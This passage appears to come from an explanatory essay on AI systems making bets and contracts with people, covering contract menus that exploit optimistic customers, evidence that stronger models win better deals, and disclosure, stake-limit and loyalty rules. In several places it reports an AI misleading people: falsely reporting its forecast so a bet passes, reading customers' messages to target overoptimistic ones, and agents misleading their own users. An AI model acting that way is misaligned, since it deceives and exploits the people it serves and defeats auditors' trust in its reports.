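Finally, the AI has to report its forecast honestly. If it falsely claimed to put the chance at 60%, the railway bet would pass. An independent log of the AI's forecasts would make such lies easier to detect, because an auditor could compare the forecasts with what happened.

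### Menus that attract optimists

A seller who doesn't know which customers are too optimistic can find out from the contracts they choose. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler work out the best menu of contracts for a party that wants to sort people by their beliefs.

To see how a menu can do this, suppose a phone service is worth $55 a month to every customer, and each customer has a 50% chance of exceeding a data limit. The company offers two plans:

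| Plan | Bill under the limit | Bill over the limit | Average bill | Average bill an optimist expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Limited | $20 | $100 | $60 | $28 |

Realistic customers choose the unlimited plan and gain $5. Optimists, who put their chance of exceeding the limit at 10%, choose the limited plan. They expect to gain $27 but lose $5 on average. The company earns $10 more from each optimist than from a realistic customer, without knowing in advance who the optimists are.

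In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, either side could be wrong, but a company with a good AI forecaster would usually be right. The AI might also be able to tell from a customer's messages how optimistic they are and offer the limited plan only to people likely to misjudge it.

Gambling laws might not cover such plans. Eliaz and Spiegler point out in *Bargaining over bets* that a bet can be explicit, take the form of a financial derivative, or be implicit in an ordinary contract.

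### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

An AI that bargains well can make a bad bet worse for the human. If the AI persuades Vera to sell the railway claim for 51 cents instead of 70, she still expects to gain a cent. But if the AI's forecast is right, she loses 39 cents on average.

There is some evidence that stronger models win better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend, during one week in December 2025. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

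The pattern is less clear when the models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gain from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. But the most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. The agents' instructions mattered much more. The patience that the researchers assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they divided the gain.

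The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the best. A program that checks the profit on each contract could prevent many of these losses, but it would need a reliable forecast to check a contract that depends on a future event.

Better information does not always help a model. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when only one side was fully informed, the less informed side got more of the gain with all five models tested. For instance, when only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 playing the buyer finished well ahead of the same model playing the seller.

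These experiments tested bargaining between AI agents over prices and quantities, so they are indirect evidence about bets between AIs and people. But they suggest that people may not notice when an agent gets them poor terms.

### Disclosure, stake limits and loyalty

The least restrictive rule would require an AI to disclose its forecast and track record before it offers a bet. Vera would then refuse to sell the claim for 70 cents if she raised her estimate from 50% to 80%, but she would still sell if she raised it only to 60%. Some of Magnani and Oprea's participants agreed to losing swaps even after seeing all the evidence, so disclosure alone would probably not protect everyone.

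A stated probability can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate overall as GPT-6 Astra, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequency of events by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Knowing how much money people had won or lost on similar bets with the same AI might help Vera more.

Limits on stakes would reduce the damage when people ignore such warnings. The limits would have to cover a person's total bets, because an AI can offer many small ones. Someone who sold ten $1 claims a day on the railway terms would lose $730 a year on average. But the limits should not apply to contracts that reduce a person's risk, because a $100 limit on payouts that protected Vera from a ruinous bet would also make her fire insurance useless.

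A duty of loyalty would go further and forbid an AI to profit at the expense of the person it serves. Vera's own assistant would have to warn her that 70 cents was a bad price, and could not buy the claim for its developer. This duty suits an assistant because people confide in it and rely on its advice. Enforcing it may be difficult, since the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments sometimes misled their own users. The duty would not suit an AI that openly acts for an insurer or a buyer, because the AI cannot put both sides first. Such an AI could still have a duty to be honest about its forecast.

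Vera could also ask her own AI for a second forecast. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 58.0, and the best model scored 58.4. If her AI also put the railway's chance of opening at 90%, she would have good reason to refuse the bet. But the models often made the same mistakes. For example, when published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening sales, the models followed them. Agreement between two AIs may therefore be less reliable than agreement between two people who made their forecasts independently.
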